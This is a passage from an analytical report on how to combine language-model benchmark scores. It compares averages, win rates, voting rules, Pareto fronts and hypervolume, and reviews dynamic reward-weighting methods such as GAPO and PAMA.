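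The medians describe typical models, but the developers most likely to cheat are probably those whose models are already near the top. For them, the advantage of mean win rate is less clear. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could move 0.98% of models into first place under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. On MMLU, the figures were 14% for the mean and 5% for each of the other two, with wide margins of error.

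The study also assumes that training on a dataset always works perfectly and never harms performance elsewhere, which exaggerates how much a developer could gain by cheating. It covers only one kind of manipulation. Under mean win rate, a developer might instead submit extra models that take wins from a rival, as D's presence helped C. Extra models would not change an average on fixed scales.

### HELM's change of rule

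HELM's developers have tried both approaches. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) ranked models by mean win rate because the tests used different measures, such as exact matches for some questions and a word-overlap score for translation. The developers considered averaging such measures hard to justify. They acknowledged that a win rate means nothing on its own, since it depends on which other models are compared.

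In March 2025, *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) switched from win rates to mean scores because win rates depend on which models are compared, and tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. A model with a mean score of 0.679 keeps that score when someone adds another model. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) still reports mean scores.

The switch to averaging scores brought back exchange rates between tests. Four of the five tests in HELM Capabilities report the share of correct or compliant answers, but the fifth, WildBench, uses language models to grade conversations from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues rescaled those grades to run from 0 to 1, so one grade point now counts as much as about 11 percentage points of accuracy in mathematics. Strength on a single test also matters more. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because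 of its high mathematics score, although other models led on the other four tests. Gordienko and colleagues point out that the change also gave up the rule that was hardest to rig in their study.

### Votes as weights

Giving each benchmark one vote is a choice of weights. Duplicated tests can distort the result even more in a vote than in a weighted sum. If two mathematics tests rank the models identically and there is one safety test, the mathematics tests outvote it on every pair of models under pairwise majority. Rofin and colleagues propose that related tests share a vote, but someone still has to decide which tests belong together and how many votes each group should get.

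The rule also assigns weights to places. The Borda count gives every step between adjacent places the same weight, while the Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The plurality rule counts only first places. When Rofin and colleagues applied different rules to GLUE, the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places from its rank by average score. Plurality and Dowdall ranked it second because people had the best results on several tasks.

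Ranks also discard the size of a gap, which is a more serious problem for safety. Among the five models in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to nearly 30% of harmful requests and Llama-3-8B to almost none. If harmful compliance and over-refusal each count as one vote, the Borda count gives DeepSeek 4 points and Llama 3. DeepSeek is two places behind Llama on harmful compliance but three places ahead on over-refusal, where they differ by about 11 percentage points. Because DeepSeek already ranks last on harmful compliance, it would keep its 4 points even if it complied with every harmful request.

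## What does a Pareto front leave undecided, and when does it mislead?

A Pareto front can be computed without weights or votes, but someone still has to choose among its members. Whatever that person uses to choose, such as a threshold or a set of weights, reintroduces the judgments that weren't needed to compute the front.

A poor system can also be on the front, because a sole top score on one objective is enough. A program that refuses every request would join A, B and C there, since none of them is as safe. Real models can qualify in a similar way. In the arithmetic tests by Srivastava and colleagues, Phi-3-mini answered only 36% of questions correctly but used 89 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) per answer. Phi-4 answered 79% correctly with 379 tokens. Phi-4 doesn't dominate Phi-3-mini because it uses more tokens, though few users would choose Phi-3-mini to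 save 290 tokens per answer.

### How quickly does the front grow?

With one objective and no ties, the front has one member. Each further objective gives every model another way to avoid being dominated. Suppose that n models have independent random scores on d objectives, with no ties, and let E(n, d) be the expected number of models on the front. Then

E(n, 1) = 1

E(n, d) = E(1, d − 1)/1 + E(2, d − 1)/2 + … + E(n, d − 1)/n

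This follows from sorting the models from best to worst on the last objective. Only the models above the i-th one can dominate it, and they already beat it on that objective. The i-th model is therefore on the front exactly when it is on the front of the first i models on the other d − 1 objectives. That smaller front has E(i, d − 1) members on average, and each of the i models is equally likely to be one of them, so the i-th model's chance is E(i, d − 1)/i. Adding up these chances gives the expected size of the whole front. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) gives the two results that combine into this formula. *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima* (2011) cites a 1978 paper on the same question.

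For 20 models and two objectives, the formula gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. The calculation continues in the middle column below.

| Objectives | Expected front, independent scores | Expected front, competing scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 19.1 |

The last column assumes that the objectives conflict. Each model's scores are at least 0 and add up to at most 1, and every combination within those limits is equally likely. A model that scores very high on one objective must therefore score low on the others, so it rarely beats a rival on everything. With five such objectives, the front excludes about one model in 20.

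The front also grows faster with the number of models when objectives conflict. Among 1,000 models, it would contain about 7.5 on average with two independent objectives, but about 55 with two competing ones. With two independent objectives, the front grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of models, n. For competing objectives, *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) proves that a closely related count grows in proportion to n^(1 − 1/d), where d is the number of objectives. With two objectives, this is the square root of n.

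Models that score well on one capability test often score well on others, which shrinks the Pareto front. If the models ranked in the same order on every objective, only the top model would be on the front. Safety and avoiding over-refusal are more likely to conflict, so a table that includes both will tend to have more models on the front than a table of capability tests alone.

### When is dominance just chance?

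Measurement error alone can put one model on the front and leave an equally good one off it. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 copies of one model on two unrelated objectives, with a fresh random sample of questions for each copy. By the same formula, ignoring ties, about 3.6 copies would be on the front on average.

Published tests by Srivastava and colleagues include a similar case. Qwen3-8B dominates Qwen3-4B on accuracy and brevity, but it is only 0.2 percentage points more accurate and only 63 tokens shorter out of about 3,000. Each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3 points across three sets of problems, so a rerun could easily reverse their order on accuracy and put both models on the Pareto front for the pair.

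*ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that makes a model stop reasoning once it has probably solved the problem. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 27.3% with the method and 27.0% without it, and its average response fell from 6,258 tokens to 4,126. On these averages, the version with the method dominates. But the 95% confidence interval for each accuracy figure extends about 14 points either way, so the results are good evidence that the method shortens responses and almost no evidence that it improves accuracy.

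Wang and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping: drawing new samples from the existing results, with replacement, and measuring how much the estimate varies. They resampled whole problems rather than individual attempts, because ten attempts at one problem are weaker evidence than one attempt at each of ten problems. To compare methods, they resampled the differences between the methods' scores on each problem. This is usually more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because a hard problem tends to lower both scores.

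In an invented example, models K and L take the same tests, and K appears to dominate L because it scores 5 points higher on capability and half a point higher on safety.

| | Capability, 500 questions | Safety, 400 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only K succeeds | 60 | 22 |
| Only L succeeds | 35 | 20 |
| K's lead | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Standard error of the lead | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 95% interval | 0.012 to 0.088 | −0.027 to 0.037 |

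If model K alone succeeds on b of n items and model L alone succeeds on c, K's lead is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Items on which both models succeed or both fail don't affect the lead.

To claim at the 5% level that K is better than L on both objectives, the evaluator needs a lead of at least 1.645 standard errors on each. K's lead is 2.6 standard errors on capability but only 0.3 on safety, so the evaluator can't make the claim. Testing two objectives doesn't require a stricter level, because K has to pass both tests. If K is really no better than L on safety, it will pass the safety test at most 5% of the time, whatever happens on capability.

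The number of models does require a correction. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and either model in a pair might dominate the other, so there are 380 possible claims. Dividing 5% by 380 raises the required lead to about 3.65 standard errors, and K would then fail on capability too. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) compares whole distributions of scores instead of averages. It also bootstraps the uncertainty and adjusts the confidence level for the number of pairs.

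Alternatively, the evaluator can bootstrap the front itself. For K and L, this means drawing 500 questions and 400 prompts with replacement, keeping both models' results on each, checking which model, if either, dominates the other, and repeating this thousands of times. K dominates L in about 65% of these samples, so L is on the front in the other 35%. Readers would learn more from seeing that percentage beside L's name than from a chart that leaves L off.

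More data would help, but confirming a small lead takes a lot of it. If K's lead on safety stayed at half a point and the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, the evaluator would need about 11,400 harmful prompts for the lead to reach 1.645 standard errors. Until then, the cautious policy is to keep L on the front, so a small test set tends to leave many models there.

Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, reduce the amount of data needed by collecting more only on models whose position is still unclear. Their method is for sites like LMArena, which collect votes between pairs of answers. For each objective, it estimates how often a model would beat a randomly chosen opponent. A rival's margin over the model is its smallest lead on any objective, since a rival must be at least as good on every objective to dominate. Once the evidence clearly puts a model on or off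 the front, the method stops sampling that model except as an opponent for others. If votes follow a standard statistical model, the final front is correct with at least the probability the evaluator chose in advance. In the hardest cases, halving the margin means about four times as many votes are needed.

Shan and colleagues also keep models that are only weakly Pareto optimal. If two models tie on coding and one is better at mathematics, both stay on the front. They argue that a user who cares only about coding has no performance reason to reject either. Their guarantee doesn't cover exact ties, though, because no finite number of votes is certain to distinguish a tie from a tiny difference. Using votes collected up to July 2025 on coding, mathematics and instruction following, they found three models on the front.

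### Missing and superfluous objectives

More data cannot correct for a missing objective. If a chart showed only over-refusal, DeepSeek-R1-7B would dominate the other four models listed from Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, despite its high rate of harmful compliance.

Adding an objective has the opposite effect. Unless two models have identical scores on all the existing objectives, a new objective can add models to the front but can't remove any, because each model on the front still beats every other model on at least one existing objective. The following table applies this to the results of Srivastava and colleagues for six Qwen3 and six Phi models.

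| Objectives | Models on the front, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 |
| Accuracy and brevity | 5 |
| Accuracy, brevity and instruction following | 5 |
| Accuracy, brevity and small size | 9 |

Adding instruction following as an objective doesn't change the front, because each of the seven dominated models is also worse at it than a model that dominates it. Adding size returns four Qwen3 models to the front, since a small model can now be dominated only by one that is at least as small. One of the four, Qwen3-8B, is there only because it is slightly more accurate and slightly briefer than Qwen3-4B. Size may matter to someone who wants to run a model on a phone, but it's irrelevant to someone who pays a provider by the token, who should use the five-model front.

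Even a meaningless objective can have this effect. If someone added a column of random numbers to the table of A, B, C and D, D would beat C in that column half the time and return to the front. A developer whose model is dominated can therefore look for a measure on which it leads and truthfully call the model Pareto optimal. The claim means little without a list of the objectives and the models compared.

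However, adding an exact copy of an objective, such as a second identical mathematics test, doesn't change the front, because it can't reverse any comparison between models. The extra test does shift a weighted average towards capability. Splitting an objective into parts, as with the nine kinds of risk in *DeepSight*, can put more models on the front. Some of those risks may matter greatly to a buyer, but leading on any one of them is enough for a model to be included.

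### Measuring a whole front

Hypervolume condenses a front into one number. The evaluator chooses a reference point, usually worse than every model of interest, and draws a box from it to each model. The hypervolume is the total area or volume that the boxes cover, with overlaps counted once. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) gives a definition equivalent to

HV(S; r) = volume of { q : r < q < s for some model s in S },

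where r is the reference point and the inequalities hold on every objective.

For A, B and C with a reference point of (0, 0), the area has three parts:

- capability from 0 to 0.50, where B reaches highest: 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45
- capability from 0.50 to 0.68, where C does: 0.18 × 0.68 = 0.1224
- capability from 0.68 to 0.90, where only A reaches: 0.22 × 0.50 = 0.11

The total is 0.6824. D adds nothing because its box lies inside C's, and no dominated model can ever add to the hypervolume.

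This calculation uses no weights, and switching a column from fractions to percentages multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor. But the reference point affects each model's contribution, which is the area that would be lost without that model. The last three columns below give these contributions.

| Reference point (capability, safety) | Total | Lost without A | Lost without B | Lost without C |
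|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6824 | 0.1100 | 0.1100 | 0.0324 |
| (0.46, 0.46) | 0.0660 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.0324 |
| (0, 0.50) | 0.2324 | 0 | 0.1100 | 0.0324 |

C's contribution is the same in every row because A and B bound the area that only C covers. A and B are at the ends of the front, so the areas that only they cover extend to the edges set by the reference point.

Each reference point has a plausible justification. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* uses zero for accuracy scores because accuracy cannot be lower. The second row follows a rule in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), which puts the reference point below the front's lowest score on each objective by a tenth of the front's range. With the first reference point, A and B together have a larger hypervolume than C alone (0.65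 versus 0.4624), but with the second, C has the larger hypervolume (0.0484 versus 0.0336). In the third row, the reference point works like a safety threshold. A's safety score of 0.50 is equal to the threshold, so A adds nothing to the hypervolume despite its capability score of 0.90.

*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) recommends deliberately using this effect by moving the reference point further away if the decision maker prefers extreme solutions. It compares two extreme points, (0, 5) and (5, 0), with four points spaced evenly between them, where lower values are better. With a reference point of (11, 11), the extremes cover an area of 96 and the other four cover 94. With (6, 6), the extremes would cover 11 and the other four 19. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), one set of solutions leads another by 44 to 40 when the reference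 point is (11, 9), but trails it by 48 to 49 when the reference point is (10, 11).

An evaluator who uses hypervolume is therefore still deciding how much an extreme model is worth, only less visibly than with weights. Publishing the reference point and repeating the calculation with another one would let readers see how much depends on it. (Developers can also use hypervolume as a training signal, which the next section covers.)

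### MoMHa

A weighted sum and hypervolume can serve different purposes in the same project. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, improve harnesses, the code around a language model that writes its prompts, decides how many calls to make and extracts the answers. Their system, also called MoMHa, uses an AI coding agent to propose new harnesses and test them, about 100 times for each type of capability task. A new harness replaces the current best one only if it has a higher value of

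R = accuracy + safety − 0.01 × (tokens / 1,000)

A percentage point of safety is thus worth a point of accuracy, and saving 1,000 tokens is worth a point of either. At this rate tokens hardly matter. The final system uses 95 fewer tokens per example than a version that optimised accuracy first and tokens second, a saving worth about 0.1 points. But an appendix quotes a formula from one of the search scripts in which saving 1,000 tokens is worth ten points, so it isn't clear which rate the search used.

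After the search, Mukherjee and Tanjim used hypervolume to compare 15 systems on accuracy, safety and token efficiency, each scaled from 0 to 1. Each system contributed 12 points, one for each language model they tested it with. MoMHa had the largest hypervolume, 0.481, against 0.362 for MH, an earlier system that optimises only accuracy. They don't state the reference point they used. The token scale has a similar effect to a reference point, since any average of 1,632 tokens or more scores 0 for efficiency.

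They attribute the gap of 0.119 to optimising several objectives instead of one. But MoMHa also searched for harnesses on three types of safety task and gave its coding agent safety instructions, while MH used a ready-made harness on those tasks without searching. The gap therefore partly reflects MoMHa's additional search.

Mukherjee and Tanjim also calculated each system's unique volume, the volume that no other system covers. MH's was zero, which they call the cleanest evidence for using several objectives. But three of the four MoMHa variants they built for comparison also had zero, and all three included at least two objectives. Unique volume also depends on which other systems are in the comparison, since adding an exact copy of MoMHa would reduce MoMHa's to zero. DSPy, a system that tunes prompts, had the lowest total hypervolume (0.181) but the highest unique volume (0.0104, just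 ahead of MoMHa's 0.0098). It is accurate but uses many tokens, so it covers a region that the others don't reach.

In the full version of MoMHa, the coding agent saw accuracy, safety and tokens separately for each earlier harness, along with a record of what happened on each example, whereas in the MoMHa-scalar variant it saw only R. Safety was 0.781 in the full version and 0.754 in the variant, and accuracy on capability tasks was 0.539 in both. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing separate scores with a weighted sum, because the variant also removed the records. Both versions also used the same weighted sum to decide which harness to keep, and both kept the safety instructions. The decline in safety came from one of the three types of safety task, and the variant did slightly better on the other two.

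In this preprint, the two researchers evaluate their own system, mainly with a joint metric they devised. The metric multiplies accuracy by safety and divides by the logarithm of the number of tokens. The safety score averages the system's scores for refusing unsafe requests and for answering harmless ones, a practice that a later section examines.

Mukherjee and Tanjim reranked 14 systems in eight ways to check that MoMHa's lead didn't come from the choice of metric. On the synthetic tasks used to develop the harnesses, MoMHa ranked first every time. On seven public benchmarks not used in the search, it ranked first under the joint metric and two close relatives of it, and second under all four weighted sums. It ranked third by count of Pareto dominance, behind two of its own variants.

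## What changes when the weights are adjusted?

Mukherjee and Tanjim kept one set of weights throughout their search. Some developers instead change the weights while a model trains, hoping to improve it. Evaluators also change weights between editions of a leaderboard or from one use to another. People call both practices dynamic weighting, but they have different purposes and risks.

### One factor for every reward

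In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring program gives each answer a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways of adjusting the rewards during training. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. Each answer scored 0 or 1 on each of three objectives. Accuracy depended on whether the answer matched the known solution, conciseness on how its length compared with the average of earlier answers, and clarity on whether it had explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second".

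The hypervolume-guided method works as follows:

1. A person chooses the weights, which stay fixed. The program tests the untrained model on a separate set of validation problems and stores its scores as the first entry in a list of undominated results.
2. The model writes eight answers to each of 64 problems. Each answer's reward is the weighted sum of its three scores.
3. The program multiplies all of these rewards by one common factor, which starts at 1, and updates the model.
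4. It tests the updated model on the validation problems and calculates how much the new scores would add to the hypervolume of the list, the volume of score space that the listed results dominate.
5. This gain sets the factor for the next batch, and any result with a positive gain joins the list.

The formula for the factor is

factor = 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(hypervolume gain)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the gain grows. The factor is 0.5 with no gain and 0.65 with a gain of 0.1, and it always stays below 2. Lu and colleagues added the minimum of 0.5 because a factor of 0 made answers longer and worse, probably because another term in the training formula then dominated.

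Since the factor multiplies every reward, it doesn't change how the objectives trade off against each other. With weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 each on conciseness and clarity, a correct answer that is neither concise nor clear earns the same as a wrong answer that is both, whatever the factor. The method changes how much each batch changes the model, much as a larger learning rate would. Lu and colleagues present dynamic weighting partly as a way to reach compromises that no fixed weighted sum can select, but there is no obvious reason to expect a common factor to do this.

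With GRPO, one of the three training algorithms in the experiments, the factor may do nothing at all. In its standard form, GRPO compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Multiplying every reward by k multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction by k, so k cancels. For example, four answers with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and doubling the rewards doesn't change them. Some variants of GRPO skip the division, and in those k would not cancel. A separate penalty for drifting from the original model could also make the cancellation inexact, though its coefficient here was only 0.001.

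The paper's abstract describes the two methods as "consistently achieving Pareto dominant solutions". The table compares fixed weights with the hypervolume-guided version of the same weights. Accuracy gets half of the weight in accuracy-focused runs, a third in balanced runs, and a quarter in efficiency-focused runs, with the rest split equally among the other objectives.

| Algorithm and weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity | Better on all three |
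|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy-focused | 0.832 → 0.850 | 701 → 619 | 0.962 → 0.970 | yes |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 → 0.825 | 687 → 683 | 0.935 → 0.955 | no |
| GRPO, efficiency-focused | 0.837 → 0.840 | 650 → 731 | 0.970 → 0.967 | no |
| REINFORCE, accuracy-focused | 0.789 → 0.805 | 837 → 827 | 0.977 → 0.988 | yes |
| REINFORCE, balanced | 0.798 → 0.788 | 872 → 837 | 0.994 → 0.978 | no |
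| REINFORCE, efficiency-focused | 0.778 → 0.790 | 676 → 618 | 0.985 → 1.000 | yes |
| RLOO, accuracy-focused | 0.827 → 0.829 | 677 → 813 | 0.965 → 0.940 | no |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 → 0.823 | 720 → 639 | 0.940 → 0.955 | yes |
| RLOO, efficiency-focused | 0.830 → 0.843 | 565 → 700 | 0.967 → 0.980 | no |

The guided version improves on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. In the other five, it improves on some objectives and gets worse on others. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim than the abstract, and a correct one, that each algorithm has at least one set of weights for which the guided version improves on all three objectives. Even then, each figure is an average over all the undominated checkpoints of a run, and Lu and colleagues point out that a better average doesn't guarantee dominance.

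If the factor does cancel under GRPO, the GRPO rows show that two equivalent runs can differ by chance by up to 0.018 in accuracy, 82 tokens in length and 0.020 in clarity. Every difference in the REINFORCE rows is smaller than that. The REINFORCE figures also come from the fastest-converging of three repeated runs, because identical settings had given very different speeds. Averaged over the three algorithms, the guided method took 64.0 steps to reach its front and fixed weights took 63.8, so the guided method did not save time.

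### Weights that follow the gradients

The other method from Lu and colleagues does change the exchange rates. It uses the gradient of each objective, which is the direction in parameter space that improves the objective fastest. A longer gradient means faster improvement. After each batch, the program calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each objective and measures its influence by multiplying it with the sum of all the gradients:

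Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₘ)

It then multiplies each weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η is a learning rate and a larger μ slows the change, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The model's next update uses the new weights.

Suppose only two parameters matter and the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for conciseness. They add up to (3, 1), so the influences are 6, 3 and 1. If η/μ is 0.1, equal weights become 0.426, 0.316 and 0.258. Accuracy gains weight because its gradient is long and because improving it also improves clarity. Similarly, in the experiments, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept rising.

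The method doesn't require anyone to state preferences, but it has some built in. Lu and colleagues derive the formula by finding the weights that would most increase the equally weighted sum of the objectives after the next update. So even though the weights change, they are chosen to increase a sum that always counts one unit of each reward equally, whatever those units are.

This matters if one of the objectives is safety. Suppose the gradients are (2, 0) for capability and (−1, 1) for safety, which partly conflict. Their influences are 2 and 0, and after ten identical updates with η/μ at 0.1, safety would have about 12% of the weight. An objective that conflicts with a stronger one tends to lose weight, which may be the opposite of what a developer wants. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between two weights stays bounded if the learning rates shrink fast enough, but the bound can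 be loose. It is e⁶, or about 403 to 1, for three objectives with equal starting weights, gradients no longer than 1 and values of η/μ that add up to 1.

The gradient-based method gave better results than the hypervolume-guided method. With GRPO, its runs averaged 0.836 for accuracy, 650 tokens and 0.980 for clarity. None of the three fixed weightings was more accurate, and they used 831 to 861 tokens. With REINFORCE, the gradient-based method beat all the fixed weightings on all three objectives. With RLOO, it gave the shortest and clearest answers but was 0.010 less accurate than the efficiency-focused weights.

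However, the fixed weights did unusually badly in this comparison. For the gradient-based experiments, Lu and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule and switched off clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. With the earlier settings, fixed efficiency-focused weights with GRPO reached 0.837, 650 tokens and 0.970, almost the same as the gradient-based method. With the new settings, the same weights gave 842 tokens, so ordinary training settings mattered about as much as the weighting. The gradient-based method reached its fronts in 6.1 fewer steps on average, but its GRPO runs took about 24 hours, compared with 14 for the hypervolume-guided runs on the same hardware.

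Lu and colleagues also tested both methods on SafeSQL, where a model writes database code that must return the right results and withstand attacks. Both methods produced better trade-offs than fixed weights. But on two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were limited because shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy. Adjusting the weights helps most when the objectives can still improve together.

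### A limit on harm instead of a weight

A developer may find it easier to set a limit on harm than to choose a weight for it. Safe RLHF (Josef Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses such a limit. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, both from people's preferences between pairs of answers. The method then trains the language model to maximise helpfulness while keeping the harmfulness score at or below zero.

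The training target combines the two scores as helpfulness − λ × cost. The multiplier λ changes during training, in the simplest version by the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (average cost − limit))

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit, giving safety more weight, and falls once the cost is below the limit. At any moment the objective is a weighted sum with λ/(1 + λ) of the weight on safety, so when λ is 3, safety has 75% of the weight. The developer sets the limit, and the algorithm searches for the weight that just satisfies it.

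The search can fail if the front has a dent. In the running example, a minimum safety score of 0.6 should lead to C. But when λ is below 1, A has the highest combined score and falls short of the minimum, so λ rises. When λ is above 1, B has the highest combined score and exceeds the minimum, so λ falls again. The search therefore never settles on C. This is an extreme case, because real training is gradual and the best attainable policies may have no dent. Still, Agnihotri (2025) notes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that methods of this kind often oscillate or satisfy their limits only weakly. The thesis proposes an alternative, MOPO, which maximises one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, and updates the model using explicit formulas.

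### GAPO and PAMA

Two methods from 2025, GAPO and PAMA, recompute the weights at each update and need neither a limit nor a list of preferences. Both build on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012. MGDA finds non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. If this shortest sum is longer than zero, a small enough step in its direction improves every objective. If its length is zero, the model is Pareto stationary, which means that no small change improves every objective at once. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto stationary, but a stationary model need not be optimal or balanced.

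Li and colleagues object that MGDA gives too little weight to objectives with a lot left to gain. Suppose the gradient for helpfulness has length 4, the gradient for harmlessness has length 1, and the two are at right angles. MGDA puts 1/17 of the weight on helpfulness, so both objectives improve at the same rate. GAPO first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p. With p = 1, helpfulness improves four times as fast as harmlessness, and with p = 2 it improves 16 times as fast.

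Whether units matter also depends on p. With p = 1, every gradient has length 1 after the division, so multiplying the helpfulness reward by ten doesn't change the direction of the update, though it does with p = 2.

Li and colleagues used GAPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with the same helpfulness and cost models as Safe RLHF. These are the results on the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied the training prompts:

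| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO dominate the starting model, Safe RLHF and MGDA on the two scores. Neither version dominates the other or either of the two models trained on a single objective. One of those single-objective models was harmless because it refused most prompts. The gains are large, but about 16% of answers were still harmful in the better case.

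The same two scoring models supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, which favours any method that is good at raising those models' scores. Li and colleagues therefore also used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of the starting model, on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. GAPO with p = 1 again beat Safe RLHF. It also clearly beat GAPO with p = 2, although the two had been close in the main test.

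Safe RLHF's result shows that a model can meet a loose limit on average cost while still giving many harmful answers. The starting model's average cost was already below zero, even though 31% of its answers were harmful, because very safe answers offset dangerous ones in the average. Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier therefore shrank quickly, leaving little weight on safety during training.

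For developers who do have preferences, Li and colleagues offer a variant that applies fixed weights to gradients of equal length. It usually did better than a weighted sum of rewards when helpfulness had 40% or 60% of the weight, but slightly worse at 20% or 80%, so the weighted sum is still competitive when one objective clearly matters more.

Comparing gradients is computationally demanding because a language model has billions of parameters. GAPO saves memory by using only the model's last layer. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which avoids the comparison. PAMA works with advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than expected on each objective, and treats negative advantages as zero. It minimises an upper bound on the length of the combined gradient, and this bound depends only on the weighted sum of the advantages.

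The solution is simple. If an answer has an advantage of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on length, all the weight goes to length and the combined signal is 0.2. If either advantage is zero, so is the signal. The rule resembles the Chebyshev score, since only the weakest objective counts, and it likewise depends on a sensible common scale. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, He and Maghsudi estimate that choosing the weights takes about 10 operations with PAMA and 10¹² with MGDA. (The model still has to go through the rest of its training.)

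He and Maghsudi report that PAMA beat both a fixed weighted sum and a less computationally demanding form of MGDA in three experiments. In each, they trained models for length and one other objective: positivity in film reviews, humor in answers, or harmlessness in answers. Length is an unusual objective to pair with harmlessness, and the two are easy to achieve together, so these tests reveal little about the conflict between helping users and refusing them.

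PAMA did very badly in Lu and colleagues' experiments, with accuracy between 0.34 and 0.38 and answers close to the maximum length. They had to write their own version because the original code wasn't public, so the failure could be due to the method, the new task or the reimplementation. GAPO and PAMA differ in their models, data and objectives, so their published results can't show which is better.

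### Weights that follow the use or the tests

One reason to change the weights is that models do different jobs. A company that wants an internal coding assistant might put more weight on capability and choose A, while one that runs a public chatbot might put more on safety and choose B. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, publishes separate Capability Indices for kinds of work such as long documents and agentic tool use, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with software. Using different weights for different kinds of work is fine as long as every model in an index is scored with the same weights. However, a vendor might quote only the results for the use in which its model looks best.

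Evaluators also change weights when a test becomes saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test barely affects their order. Replacing it with a harder test separates these models again but lowers their total scores. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, led GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, with 33.2%. If a model's 95% on a test weighted at 10% were replaced by a 33.2% on a harder one, its total on a 100-point index would fall by 6.2 points, though the model was no worse.

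Safety tests need different treatment from capability tests, which stop being informative once every model passes them. Every model passing a safety test is the desired result, and the test can still detect failures in later models. An evaluator can take such a test out of the average and keep it as a threshold.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The best-known index of Artificial Analysis, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of capability tests. It went through several versions in 2026:

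| Version | Main changes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | New, harder tests in four equally weighted categories | Top models at 50 or below, after 73 on the previous version |
| 4.1, June | Three tests upgraded, one removed, more weight on agentic tasks | – |
| 4.1.1, August | New grading models and an updated banking test | Claude Opus 5 first with 63 |
| 4.2, 4 September | Two tests added, a saturated science test removed | Claude Fable 5.1 first, GPT-6 Astra second |
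| 4.3, September | Two tests replaced, category weights unchanged | Fable 5.1 and Astra joint first with 53, Opus 5 at 51 |
| 5.0 | Four categories at 25% each | – |

VentureBeat reported the fall from 73 to 50. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, says the equal 25% weights are from version 5.0. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 weighted agents and general tasks at 30% each, and coding and science at 20% each.

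According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 63 in August to 51 on version 4.3. Because the set of tests changed, the drop does not by itself show that the model got worse. The 12-point difference also can't be used to convert other models' scores, since each model's change depends on how it does on the tests that were added and removed.

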